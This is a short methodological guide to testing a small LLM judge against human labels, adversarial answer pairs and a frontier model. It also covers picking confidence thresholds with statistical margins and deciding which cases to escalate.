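1. **Collect pairs from the intended use and have people label them.** Public benchmarks may contain different kinds of question, and the judge may have trained on them. Use one part of the set to choose a confidence threshold and keep the other part for testing it.
2. **Add adversarial pairs.** LLMBar's Neighbor method works with a developer's own data: pair a plain answer to one question with a polished answer to a similar question, then check by hand that the plain answer really is better. If the questions have right answers, add correctness pairs too.
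3. **Run every pair in both orders on three models:** the small judge, its untuned base model and a frontier model. The base model shows whether judge training helped on this task, and the frontier model shows what the small judge would be giving up.
4. **Compare the small judge and the frontier model on the pairs the small judge would keep.** Calculate the loss separately for ordinary, adversarial and correctness pairs, because a good average can hide a bad result on one type.

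The threshold needs a margin for error. Li and colleagues found that when they had about 100 local labels, choosing the threshold that performed best on the labelled pairs gave a 45% risk that accuracy would fall more than two points below the target. Using a cautious confidence bound instead cut the risk to about 5%, and setting a separate threshold for each kind of task cut it to under 1%.

A test needs enough adversarial pairs to show that the small judge's error rate is low. If the judge makes no mistakes on 30 adversarial pairs that it decides without handing them over, its true error rate on such pairs could still be almost 10%. With no mistakes on 60 pairs, the rate could still be about 5%.

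If the small judge matches the frontier model on ordinary pairs but not on adversarial ones, lowering the confidence threshold won't help, and raising it may not help much. It's safer to send the frontier model every case in certain categories, such as long instructions with several requirements, however confident the small judge is. If the judge will be used in training, the developer should also train a small model on each judge's labels and compare the results, since the judge that does better on the test set may not produce the better model. The developer should repeat the check when the responses start coming from newer models.
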